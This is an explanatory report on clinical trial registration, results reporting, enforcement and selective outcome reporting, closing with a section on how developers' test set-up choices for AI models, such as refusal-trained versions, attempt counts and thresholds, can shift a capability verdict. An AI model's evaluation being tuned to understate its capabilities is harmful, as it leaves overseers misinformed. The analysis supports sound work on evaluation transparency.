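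Independent trials can also get doses wrong. CATIE, a large publicly funded trial of antipsychotics, gave patients an average of about 20 mg of olanzapine a day. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, the equivalent dose of its competitor ziprasidone would have been 160 mg, but patients received about 113 mg. Heres and colleagues pointed out that company trials are often better run than independent ones, which in their sample had as few as nine patients per group.

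### Who can reject a bad comparator

Registration makes many of these choices visible before the results exist. Zhang and colleagues compared the entries for 453 cancer trials in China's public registry with treatment guidelines issued before each trial received ethical approval, and found suboptimal controls in 60 trials (13%). In principle, anyone could have made the same comparison before the first patient enrolled. But registry staff do not decide whether a comparator is fair, and all 60 trials were registered. Registration improves a design only if somebody with the power to object reads the entry.

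Ethics committees can block a trial that uses a poor comparator, since no trial can start without their approval. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main statement of research ethics, generally requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. Yet ethics committees had approved all 60 of the Chinese trials, which involved 18,610 participants. Committees may not have a specialist in every type of cancer, and a slightly wrong dose of a rival drug is much harder to notice than a placebo.

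Regulators can refuse to approve the drug or limit its use. Citeline's *Piqray* reported that European reviewers thought the comparator in the main trial of Piqray, a breast cancer drug, might have distorted the results in the drug's favour, and the review ended in a restricted approval. *Twelve mutations, three trials, and five different labels* reported that the EMA also restricted certain prostate cancer drugs because some of the trial patients had not received chemotherapy. By then, though, the patients had already been through the trials. Regulators also mainly ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and a drug can pass that test without being better than the best alternative. The FDA approved every drug in the two studies by Hilal and colleagues.

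Companies can learn a regulator's view earlier, at scientific advice meetings while they are still planning a trial. These meetings are probably the best opportunity to change a comparator, because nobody has enrolled yet and the regulator will later judge the results. However, the advice is generally not binding, and a regulator may accept a comparator of little use to doctors. IQWiG (2025), the German institute that assesses the benefit of new drugs, urged the EMA to encourage trials that also produce the evidence doctors, patients and health insurers need.

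The people who decide which drugs to prescribe and pay for can also penalise companies for choosing a bad comparator. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee's choice of comparator feeds into price negotiations, so a company that tested its drug against something else has a weaker case for a high price. Guideline writers seem less demanding. Glaus, Meier and colleagues looked at how often an influential set of American cancer guidelines gave new drugs its top rating. The average was 46% of patient groups where the comparator was appropriate and 40% where it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

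Heres and colleagues suggested that regulators review protocols before trials begin, so that sponsors can correct obvious flaws. They also proposed that sponsors ask the rival drug's manufacturer what dose to use and how quickly to increase it. That company knows the drug best and has no reason to recommend dosing that would put it at a disadvantage.

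## How trial registration became compulsory and how the rules are enforced

The idea of a trial registry came from John Simes, a cancer specialist who suspected that the published trials were misleading. In 1986 he pooled trials in advanced ovarian cancer that had compared one chemotherapy drug with a combination. In the published trials, patients on the combination lived about 16% longer, a statistically significant difference. He then pooled the trials listed in an international cancer database, whether or not they had been published. In these trials the advantage was 5%, which could easily have been chance. In *Publication Bias: The Case for an International Registry of Clinical Trials*, he argued that researchers should list every trial when it starts.

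In 1988, the US Congress ordered the government to create a database of AIDS trials because patients and activists wanted to know which experimental drugs they could try. A 1997 law extended this requirement to trials of drugs for any serious or life-threatening disease, and the National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to carry it out. Sponsors had to state a trial's purpose, who could join, where it was and whom to contact. They did not have to name a primary outcome, because that information is of little use to a patient looking for a trial. The law set no penalty for sponsors who ignored it, and Sim and Detmer (2005) noted in *Beyond Trial Registration* that compliance with such laws had been incomplete.

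### A lawsuit and a rule from the journals

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud over paroxetine, the antidepressant in Study 329. He accused the company of running at least five trials in children and adolescents, publishing only one, and concealing evidence that the drug worked poorly and might increase suicidal thinking. GSK denied wrongdoing and settled within three months for $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. But it also agreed to post summaries of its trial results on a public website.

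That website mattered more than the money. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used it to find unpublished trials of rosiglitazone, GSK's diabetes drug, and pooled them with the published trials. They calculated that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug. Later evidence was less alarming, but outsiders could not have done the calculation without the website.

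Journal editors acted before Congress did. In September 2004 a committee that included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* announced that their journals would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and researchers with older trials had until September 2005 to register them. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose 73% in those five months, from 13,153 to 22,714.

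The rule worked quickly because editors could enforce it with little effort. They could look up the registration date and send back a paper that didn't comply, without investigating anyone or going to court. Sponsors had a lot to lose, because companies use articles in leading journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs, and academics need those articles for their careers. Registering was free, and anyone who missed the deadline could not fix the mistake later. The rule even led companies to register trials they would later prefer to hide, since nobody knew at the start which ones those would be.

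Getting useful entries was harder. Zarin and colleagues found that companies had left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 studies registered by industry over those five months. Many other entries were vague. In 2005 the editors adopted a standard from the World Health Organization (WHO), a minimum data set of 20 items that has since grown to 24. It includes the name of the primary outcome and how and when researchers will measure it. An adequate entry for velatrine would be "change in monthly migraine days, from patient diaries, in the third month of treatment" rather than just "migraine".

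### The laws on registration and results

Researchers who had registered a trial still had no duty to disclose its results. Congress imposed one in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007, after controversies over paroxetine, rosiglitazone and Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had withdrawn because of its heart risks. The Act made registration compulsory for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year, and allowed the FDA to fine those who did not.

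For years sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the Act covered. The government settled most of these disagreements in a regulation called the Final Rule, published in 2016 and effective from January 2017. The rule also extended results reporting to trials of products that the FDA had not approved. This closed a large gap, because companies often don't seek approval for a drug after a failed trial.

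The European Union went further in its Clinical Trials Regulation, which it adopted in 2014 and began applying in January 2022. A sponsor uses a single online portal to apply for permission to run a drug trial, and the public registry draws on the same application, so the sponsor can't legally start the trial without registering it. The sponsor must also post a summary of the results and a version for lay readers, normally within a year of the trial's end.

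### What becomes public, and when

Suppose velatrine's maker enrols its first American patient on 1 March 2024 and collects the last diary it needs for the primary outcome on 30 June 2025. The table shows what US law requires it to disclose.

| Information | Deadline for velatrine's maker |
|---|---|
| Sponsor, drug, comparator, who may join, planned number of participants, primary and secondary outcomes | 22 March 2024 (21 days after the first enrolment) |
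| Summary results, including harms | 30 June 2026 (one year after the last primary outcome measurement) |
| Full protocol and analysis plan | With the results |
| Each participant's data | No duty to publish |

The law therefore allows registration up to three weeks after a trial begins, whereas the journals require it beforehand. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the Declaration of Helsinki has also called for registration before the start since 2008, and for reporting of results since 2013.

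The analysis plan is the weakest part of the arrangement. Velatrine's maker can keep it private until June 2026, a year after it has the data. If the maker is seeking approval for a new drug or a new use, it can postpone the results further, and the plan with them. It may also black out trade secrets. The sponsor supplies the date on the plan's cover page, and no outsider has to see the plan before it is posted. A sponsor could therefore still make a claim like GSK's about the timing of the Study 329 plan, and outsiders could not check it. Some sponsors do choose to post their plans early.

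Sponsors may edit their entries, including the primary outcome, while a trial is running. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version with its date, so readers can see what changed and when. National Library of Medicine staff check entries for missing or inconsistent information.

A lot of research isn't covered by the law. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) lists observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments, early feasibility studies of devices, and phase 1 trials, the small first tests of a drug's safety. A preliminary FDA analysis found that fewer than 15% of the studies registered as starting between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be subject to the legal requirements. Sponsors registered the rest for other reasons, such as a funder's conditions or the journals' rule. The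 US National Institutes of Health, for example, requires all the trials it funds, including phase 1 and behavioural trials, to be registered and to report results.

### How many sponsors post their results

*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) identified 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the 2007 Act probably covered. Sponsors had posted results for 13.4% of them within a year and for 38.3% by September 2013. These figures overstate noncompliance because the researchers had to estimate which trials the Act covered. After reviewing a sample more closely, they judged that 45% of the industry-funded trials in it had not been required to report.

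The Final Rule made compliance with reporting requirements much easier to measure. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials and, on time or late, for 63.8%. The other 1,523 trials had no posted results. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

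DeVito and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences between trials, the odds of posting results on time were about three times as high for drug companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. US government bodies did worst, posting results on time for 31.4% of trials. The odds of ever posting results were 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest.

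This looks more like disorganisation than concealment, since large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines and hospital doctors usually don't. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a commentary on an FDA law blog, Wicks and Clissold (2026) likewise blamed most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which fits that explanation less well.

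Sponsors in the United States seem to be withholding fewer results than before. In April 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no reported results. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article from a campaign group, cited an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The equivalent figure in 2019 was 36%. The methods may differ, and neither new figure measures how many sponsors met the deadline.

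Europe's record is similar. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) examined 7,274 trials whose results were due under an older EU rule and found that sponsors had complied in about half. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that a study published this year found half of European medicine trials violating the new transparency law. Twenty health groups complained to the European Medicines Agency in June, and in July it announced measures to improve reporting.

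### Fines that nobody has paid

The 2007 Act allows the FDA to fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for all violations handled in one proceeding. If the sponsor has not corrected them within 30 days of being notified, the FDA can add up to $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments have raised both limits to $15,107, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). If velatrine's maker ignored the FDA for a year after those 30 days, it could owe about $5.5 million. The government can also withhold federal grants, which would matter more to a university than to a drug company.

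Enforcement starts with a Pre-Notice, a letter asking the sponsor to check its records and submit anything missing. If the sponsor does not fix the problem, the FDA may issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and fines can follow. Wicks and Clissold reported that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's public table, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, lists all eight recipients and records no fines. Two of the recipients are individual doctors, and none is among the largest drug companies.

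TranspariMED also reported in 2026 that the FDA had never imposed a fine under these rules. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. That figure is best read as a measure of how much lawbreaking the FDA tolerated rather than of lost revenue, because most sponsors would surely have posted their results once the daily fines began.

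The FDA has been restrained partly because it must show that the law covers a particular trial before it can act, which can mean reviewing confidential files one trial at a time. It also concentrates on cases that pose the greatest risk to public health or participants. Califf and colleagues, who included FDA staff, described the letters as very effective for the trials that received them. If they are right, the agency may not need to issue many fines, but it would need to send far more letters.

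Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA for more notices, fines where appropriate and a public list of Pre-Notices. The agency replied in February 2024. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it agreed to publish the Pre-Notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not completed the National Library of Medicine's quality checks. It had never before sent targeted emails on this scale. TranspariMED thought that most of the institutions were hearing from the agency about their obligations for the first time, and expected hundreds of missing results to appear. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".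 In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The journal editors could impose a much smaller penalty than the FDA, but researchers could expect them to use it. Researchers who didn't register a trial risked rejection from every journal that followed the editors' rule, while sponsors that failed to post required results could reasonably expect to hear nothing from the FDA for years. The likelihood of a penalty seems to have mattered more than its size, although the comparison is imperfect because registering a trial takes much less work than preparing its full results.

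### What the drug regulator sees

A registry publishes what sponsors submit without rerunning the analysis. The regulator reruns the analysis for drugs that a company wants to sell. An AI registry on its own would lack this second check.

Before testing velatrine on Americans, its maker has to send the FDA a protocol. The agency then has 30 days to object. Its main concern at this point is safety, but it can also block a later-stage trial if the design clearly can't meet the trial's stated objectives.

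Before a large trial that will decide approval, the company can go beyond the usual advice meeting and ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment. The FDA then reviews the trial's design and planned analysis, usually within 45 days. If the two sides agree, the FDA can't later reject the design unless an important scientific problem has come to light since the trial began. This protection gives the company its own reason to commit to a design early.

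Under international guidelines, a company should finalise its analysis plan before it learns who received which treatment. When it applies for approval, FDA statisticians work from the raw data and can run analyses other than the planned one. If velatrine's maker had left the 40 people who quit out of its analysis, a reviewer could put them back in and see whether the drug still showed a benefit. European reviewers have mostly relied on companies' own analyses, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not begin a pilot scheme to examine patient-level data until 2022.

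This review also has gaps. A university testing an old drug, or a company running a trial purely for marketing, may never submit its data to a regulator. The FDA also has little control over what journals print, as the antidepressant trials showed. It publishes its reviews of approved drugs, but few doctors read them, and it only began routinely publishing its rejection letters in 2025.

A regulator with all the data can also disregard the registered plan. In 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. When the remaining data came in, a high dose appeared to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's statistical reviewer and nearly all of its outside advisers thought this was too little evidence. The agency approved aducanumab in 2021 anyway, on the grounds that the drug cleared protein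 deposits from the brain. Biogen had registered a different primary outcome, a score of memory and daily functioning, so critics could show which measure the agency had set aside.

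## Whether registration reduced selective reporting

Biogen's trials of aducanumab received more scrutiny than most, so they may not show whether registration has made drug research more honest in general. It helps to ask three separate questions: do researchers register trials before starting them, do their articles report the outcomes they registered, and have the results become more trustworthy? The first two are easy to measure, and the findings are fairly discouraging. The third matters more but is much harder to measure.

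### Late and vague entries

Suppose velatrine's maker waits until its migraine trial is over, sees that only painkiller use improved, and registers painkiller use as the primary outcome. Its article will then match its registry entry. Registration commits researchers only if they register before seeing any results and name the outcome precisely enough for someone else to check.

Many trials lack a registry entry that readers can usefully compare with the published article. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, took a random sample of trial reports from 2011 to 2015 and looked for the registry entries of 559 trials. Researchers had registered 92 of these trials (16%) only after the trial ended, and four not at all. For another 74 (13%), the entry gave no primary outcome or an unclear one. Together, these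 made up about three in ten of the trials. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for articles that mentioned a registry.

*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials without filtering them in this way. All were published in December 2012, more than seven years after the journal editors' rule took effect. Researchers had registered 53% of the trials at some point, but only 20% no later than a month after the trial began.

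The rule seems to have worked well at the most prestigious journals but inconsistently elsewhere. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* (Fleming, Koletsi and colleagues, 2015) found that researchers had preregistered 89% of the trials in five leading medical journals. In Odutayo's sample from the wider group of journals associated with the editors' committee, the figure was 30%.

Late registration can be innocent. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, identified 142 trials registered late. In 88 of them, the researchers registered before they finished collecting data on the primary outcome. Someone who registers in the third month of a properly blinded trial probably doesn't know yet which outcome will look best. But readers have to take that on trust, which registration was supposed to make unnecessary.

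### Articles that don't match the registry

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that compared registry entries with the resulting articles. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%. Among studies that used only outcomes registered in advance, the median was higher, at 41%. This is probably because researchers who register late copy their outcomes from an analysis they have already done, so their registry entries match their articles.

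Chen and colleagues got a similar result from a broader sample. They examined the 389 trials in which researchers had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended, though not necessarily before it began. In 130 of these (33%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Most often, researchers omitted the registered outcome or stopped calling it primary (66 trials). In 40 trials they introduced a new primary outcome, and in 17 they reported the registered outcome at a different time point from the one registered.

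Eight of the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed tried to find out how much of this is selective reporting and how much is sloppiness or sensible changes that nobody wrote down. In the median study, half of the changes favoured a statistically significant result. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't tell whether many of the changes favoured such a result or not.

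Chen and colleagues instead compared effect sizes and found that trials that had changed their primary outcome reported effects about 16% larger than trials that had kept it (ratio of odds ratios 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). For example, if trials that kept their outcome found that treatment cut the odds of a bad result by 20%, trials that changed it would find a cut of about 33%.

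One would expect this if researchers were switching to whichever outcome did best, but the evidence is weaker than the confidence interval suggests. The difference almost vanished when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two treatment groups (the ratio rose to 0.96). Trials that changed their outcome were also weaker in other ways. In 30% of them, compared with 18% of the others, the researchers either had not analysed patients in their assigned groups or had not made clear whether they had. The main result held after adjusting for such differences, but the trials still tested different treatments for different diseases.

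Studies of single fields don't all find a bias towards positive results. Lancee, Lemmens and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized-controlled trials investigating antipsychotic drugs*, found mismatches between registered and published primary outcomes in 11 of 48 trials. Researchers had added 14 new primary outcomes, of which seven were positive, compared with 68% of published primary outcomes overall. With only 14 added outcomes, though, the study could easily have missed a real bias.

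Lancee and colleagues also compared each article with the latest version of the registry entry, so they would have counted an outcome as matching even if the sponsor had already edited the entry to fit the article. Researchers had changed 14% of the registered primary outcomes after their trials began, and no article mentioned a change to its registered outcomes.

A more recent audit suggests that the problem persists. *Planned, ongoing and completed tuberculosis treatment trials in Brazil, Russia, India, China, and South Africa* (Mathebula, Mapahla and colleagues, 2022) found that 31 of 101 published trials reported a different primary outcome from the one in the registry. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* (Taylor and Gorman, 2022) found worse results in trials of programmes to change people's health habits. The table compares these audits.

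| Audit | Trials examined | Registered before the start | Mismatched primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming and colleagues | Five leading medical journals, 2013 | 89% | 25 of 137 (18%) |
| Lancee and colleagues | Antipsychotic drugs | 52% | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Mathebula and colleagues | Tuberculosis | 64% | 31 of 101 (31%) |
| Taylor and Gorman | Behavioural health | 50% | 37 of 53 (70%) |

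The 70% is not quite comparable with the other figures, because Taylor and Gorman also counted entries that were too vague to check. In 19 of the 53 trials, researchers had registered in advance but had not explicitly defined the primary outcome. Taylor and Gorman had to change the registered plan for their own study. They had planned to use published protocols as the record of what researchers intended, but found that researchers had submitted most of these protocols after the trial began. They switched to registry entries, widened the range of years and explained these changes in the article, as researchers should when they deviate from a registered plan.

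These figures aren't comparable with the 62% that Chan and colleagues found in Danish trials from the 1990s, so the difference doesn't show that registration halved the problem. The Danish team had full protocols from ethics committees, whereas most of these audits relied on short registry entries, which give researchers less to contradict. There is no good series of measurements, made in the same way before and after 2005, that would show whether registration reduced selective reporting.

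### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The most dramatic evidence that registration changed results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Kaplan and Irvin identified 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication and none of the earlier ones.

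Registration is a plausible cause because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present any result as the main one, the success rate might have been close to what it was before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline in the success rate. Tougher comparators don't explain it, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Publication bias doesn't either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, and hiding failures would have raised the success rate. Two explanations remained possible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become much more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin accepted that they couldn't show registration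 had caused the decline.

Their own list of trials gives further reason for doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. In most of those 18, investigators had presumably chosen a primary outcome and begun enrolling patients before they could have registered there, and the registry did not require a primary outcome in its early years. Registering before publication may still have discouraged some switching, but these trials are a poor test of registration in advance.

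The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than a patient's chance of dying or having a heart attack. Later trials mostly counted deaths and heart attacks. This change can't explain the whole decline, because successes also fell among trials whose primary outcome was death or another clinical event, from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

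Disappointing results are not unusual in trials of this kind either. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that only 33 significantly favoured the new treatment on the primary outcome. Heart research clearly changed around 2000, and stricter reporting habits were probably part of that change. The registry seems to have arrived too late to account for most of it.

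### Registered and unregistered trials compared

Another approach is to compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period. Dechartres and colleagues did this within meta-analyses, so the trials they compared addressed the same medical question. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger effects than trials registered in advance. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes 1, the value for no difference.

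Even if the difference is real, registration may not have caused it. The median unregistered trial had 87 participants, compared with 242 for trials registered in advance, and small trials often report larger effects for reasons unrelated to registration. Dechartres and colleagues had too small a sample to separate the effect of registration from that of trial size.

Odutayo and colleagues studied more trials but used a cruder measure, namely whether the primary outcome favoured the treatment. It did in 61% of unregistered trials and 52% of registered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and some design features, registered trials were 0.87 times as likely as unregistered ones to report a favourable primary outcome (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

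The ratio was nearly the same for trials that researchers had registered on time (0.87) and those they had registered late (0.88). If committing early made the difference, the difference should have been larger among trials registered on time. The similar ratios suggest that researchers who register at all, even late, also tend to run more careful trials. Odutayo and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that registration made a difference.

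Trials with professional help are more likely to be registered. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* found that researchers in Switzerland had registered 103 of the 104 trials that used a specialist clinical trials unit and 329 of the 369 that did not. These units may improve a trial in many ways besides reminding researchers to register it.

Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. Among the 425 trials with usable results in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials had favourable findings, compared with 64% of registered ones. But only 35 of the trials were unregistered. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 169 acupuncture trials and found practically no difference between registered and unregistered ones.

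### Results that only just succeed

Economists have looked for signs of manipulation in the distribution of reported results. A result is significant at the 5% level if its p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance alone, is below 0.05. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance (p-hacking) or leave out results that narrowly miss it (selective reporting), there will be suspiciously many p-values just below 0.05 and too few just above it. The economists convert each p-value into a z-score, which is 1.96 at the 5% threshold and higher for smaller p-values. Without manipulation, the distribution of z-scores should be smooth around 1.96. A sudden jump there suggests p-hacking or selective reporting, though the test can't distinguish between them.

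Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, applied this test to mid-stage (phase II) and late-stage (phase III) drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no bunching just past the threshold overall, but they did find a jump in phase III results from small companies.

Phase III trials also produced more significant results than phase II trials. Companies mostly continue with drugs that did well in phase II, so one would expect more successes in phase III even without selective reporting. Adda and colleagues found that this selection explained almost the entire excess for large companies but left part of it unexplained for small ones.

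This is reassuring about large drug companies, but it isn't strong evidence for registration. The curve might be smooth because the FDA can rerun a company's analysis, or because sponsors that post their results are more scrupulous than those that don't. The test also misses the crudest form of outcome switching. If velatrine's maker replaced migraine days with painkiller use, and painkiller use had a p-value of 0.001, the result would be too far from the threshold to raise suspicion.

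Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, came closer to testing registration itself. Using 4,810 trials from the same registry, they compared trials registered by their start date with those registered later. Primary outcomes showed a clear jump at the 5% threshold in the late group and none in the on-time group. Secondary outcomes, where less is at stake, showed no jump in either group.

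The difference persisted when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor, so honest companies registering on time can't be the whole explanation. But a company might still register late the trials it runs carelessly, and they admitted that their evidence was not conclusive. It is still the best evidence so far that timely registration goes with cleaner results. They also cited mixed findings from earlier studies. One found that registration reduced the advantage of sponsors' drugs in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, and another found that the journals' requirement had no effect on publication bias.

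### Registration without an analysis plan

A registry entry can specify a trial's primary outcome without specifying how the researchers will analyze the data. Fleming and colleagues found that in 120 of 137 trials, the article stated which patients the researchers had included in the analysis but the registry entry did not. In 74 trials, the article reported results for subgroups of patients that the entry did not mention.

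Economists also run randomised experiments, for instance on the effects of cash grants or job training, and have their own registry. Some post a complete analysis plan there, and others little more than a description of the project. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from experiments in 15 leading economics journals. They found no overall difference in p-hacking between registered and unregistered studies, but significantly less of it in registered studies that had a complete analysis plan. Their explanation is that researchers often register without a plan, or with one too loose to constrain what they do once they have the data.

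Again, the researchers chose for themselves whether to register and whether to write a full plan. Economists who wrote one may have been more careful, or may have had more money and time, so the study doesn't prove that requiring everyone to write a plan would have the same effect. It is stronger evidence that registration alone does little, because if careful economists were also more likely to register, registered studies should have looked better even if registration had no effect.

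Decker and Ottaviani found cleaner results among drug trials registered on time, even though sponsors rarely put a full analysis plan in the registry at that stage. This may be because a company seeking approval has usually given the FDA a protocol describing its methods of analysis, so it has committed to more than the registry entry shows. Economists have no such regulator, and for the most part AI developers don't either, so the economists' experience is the more relevant warning for anyone who would copy the drug registry's short form.

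### Why nobody corrects the mismatches

Anyone could have found the discrepancies in these audits by comparing the article with its registry entry, and peer reviewers were the obvious people to do so before publication. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed an article about a clinical trial. Only 232 (34%) had looked at the registry entry. The true share may be lower, because most of the people they contacted did not reply and those who did may have cared more about the subject.

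Of the reviewers who looked at the registry entry, 89% said they had mentioned discrepancies in their comments, but only 20% had advised the editor against accepting the article. Among those who didn't look, about a third said the manuscript had no registration number, and another third said they lacked the time. A quarter thought the entry wouldn't be useful, which is understandable given how vague many entries are.

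Nobody was clearly responsible for comparing articles with the registry, either. When Mathieu and colleagues asked who should do it, 31% chose the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer. Thirteen reviewers had skipped the check because they assumed the journal had already done it.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) spent six weeks in late 2015 checking trial reports for journals and sending them the results. They compared every trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* with its protocol or, if no protocol was available, its registry entry. They used a reporting standard called CONSORT, which allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change in the article. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of supporters.

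Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the standard. On average, an article included more than five outcomes that were not in the plan and were not labeled as additions. The team wrote to the journals about each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of five months, while the *BMJ* and *Annals* put all of theirs online promptly.

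Most of the discrepancies behind the 87% concerned secondary outcomes, so the figure sounds worse than it is. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, including 27 of 28 in the *New England Journal*. An editor could reasonably think that a missing secondary outcome doesn't always deserve a published correction.

The editors' other arguments were weaker. Those at *Annals* objected that plans can turn out to be wrong and that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". But Goldacre and colleagues had counted every openly declared change as correct reporting, so they were asking only for changes to be disclosed. Two journals cited a lack of space, although their articles had included unplanned outcomes. *JAMA* suggested that inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* pointed out that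 any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry, but this took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

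## How the choice of test set-up can change an AI evaluation's verdict

Anyone with a few hours to spare can compare a drug trial's article with its registry entry. Readers of an AI developer's safety report usually can't make that comparison, because the developer has published no dated plan. The argument for asking developers to register one has four premises:

1. Developers choose how to test a model after seeing results, and their choices change the verdict on whether it has crossed a capability threshold.
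2. They could write an adequate plan in advance.
3. Somebody would notice if they departed from it.
4. Being noticed would change how they behave.

If any of these premises is false, registration will produce little besides paperwork. The first premise needs evidence both that the set-up can change a verdict and that developers choose set-ups with the results in view. There is plenty of evidence that the set-up matters, but much less about how developers use their freedom to choose it.

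### What an evaluator can choose

Suppose a developer wants to know whether Tessel, a hypothetical AI model, can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer writes 100 questions and decides that a score of 60% would be concerning. It still has many decisions to make about the test, and it could still change the 60% threshold.

| Choice | Makes Tessel look less capable | Makes Tessel look more capable |
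|---|---|---|
| Model version | One trained to refuse dangerous requests | One with the refusals trained out |
| Prompt | The bare question | Instructions refined over many trial runs |
| Tools | None | Web search, code and specialist software |
| Number of attempts | One | Thirty, counting the best |
| Token budget (how much text the model may produce while working) | Small | Large |
| Refusals | Count them as wrong answers | Ask again, or leave them out |
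| Grader | Demands every step | Gives partial credit |
| Tasks | The hardest questions | A representative mix |
| Human baseline | Leading specialists | Students |
| Threshold | 80% | 60% |

Some of these choices can change the verdict on their own. If Tessel answers 50 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 50% when refusals count as wrong and 62.5% when they are left out. The number of attempts matters even more on hard questions. If Tessel solves a problem one time in five, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

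Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model in February 2026, shows how much such choices matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the model scored 55.1% at its low effort setting, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. But on another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, its score was slightly lower at maximum effort (59.5%) than at high effort (62.7%).

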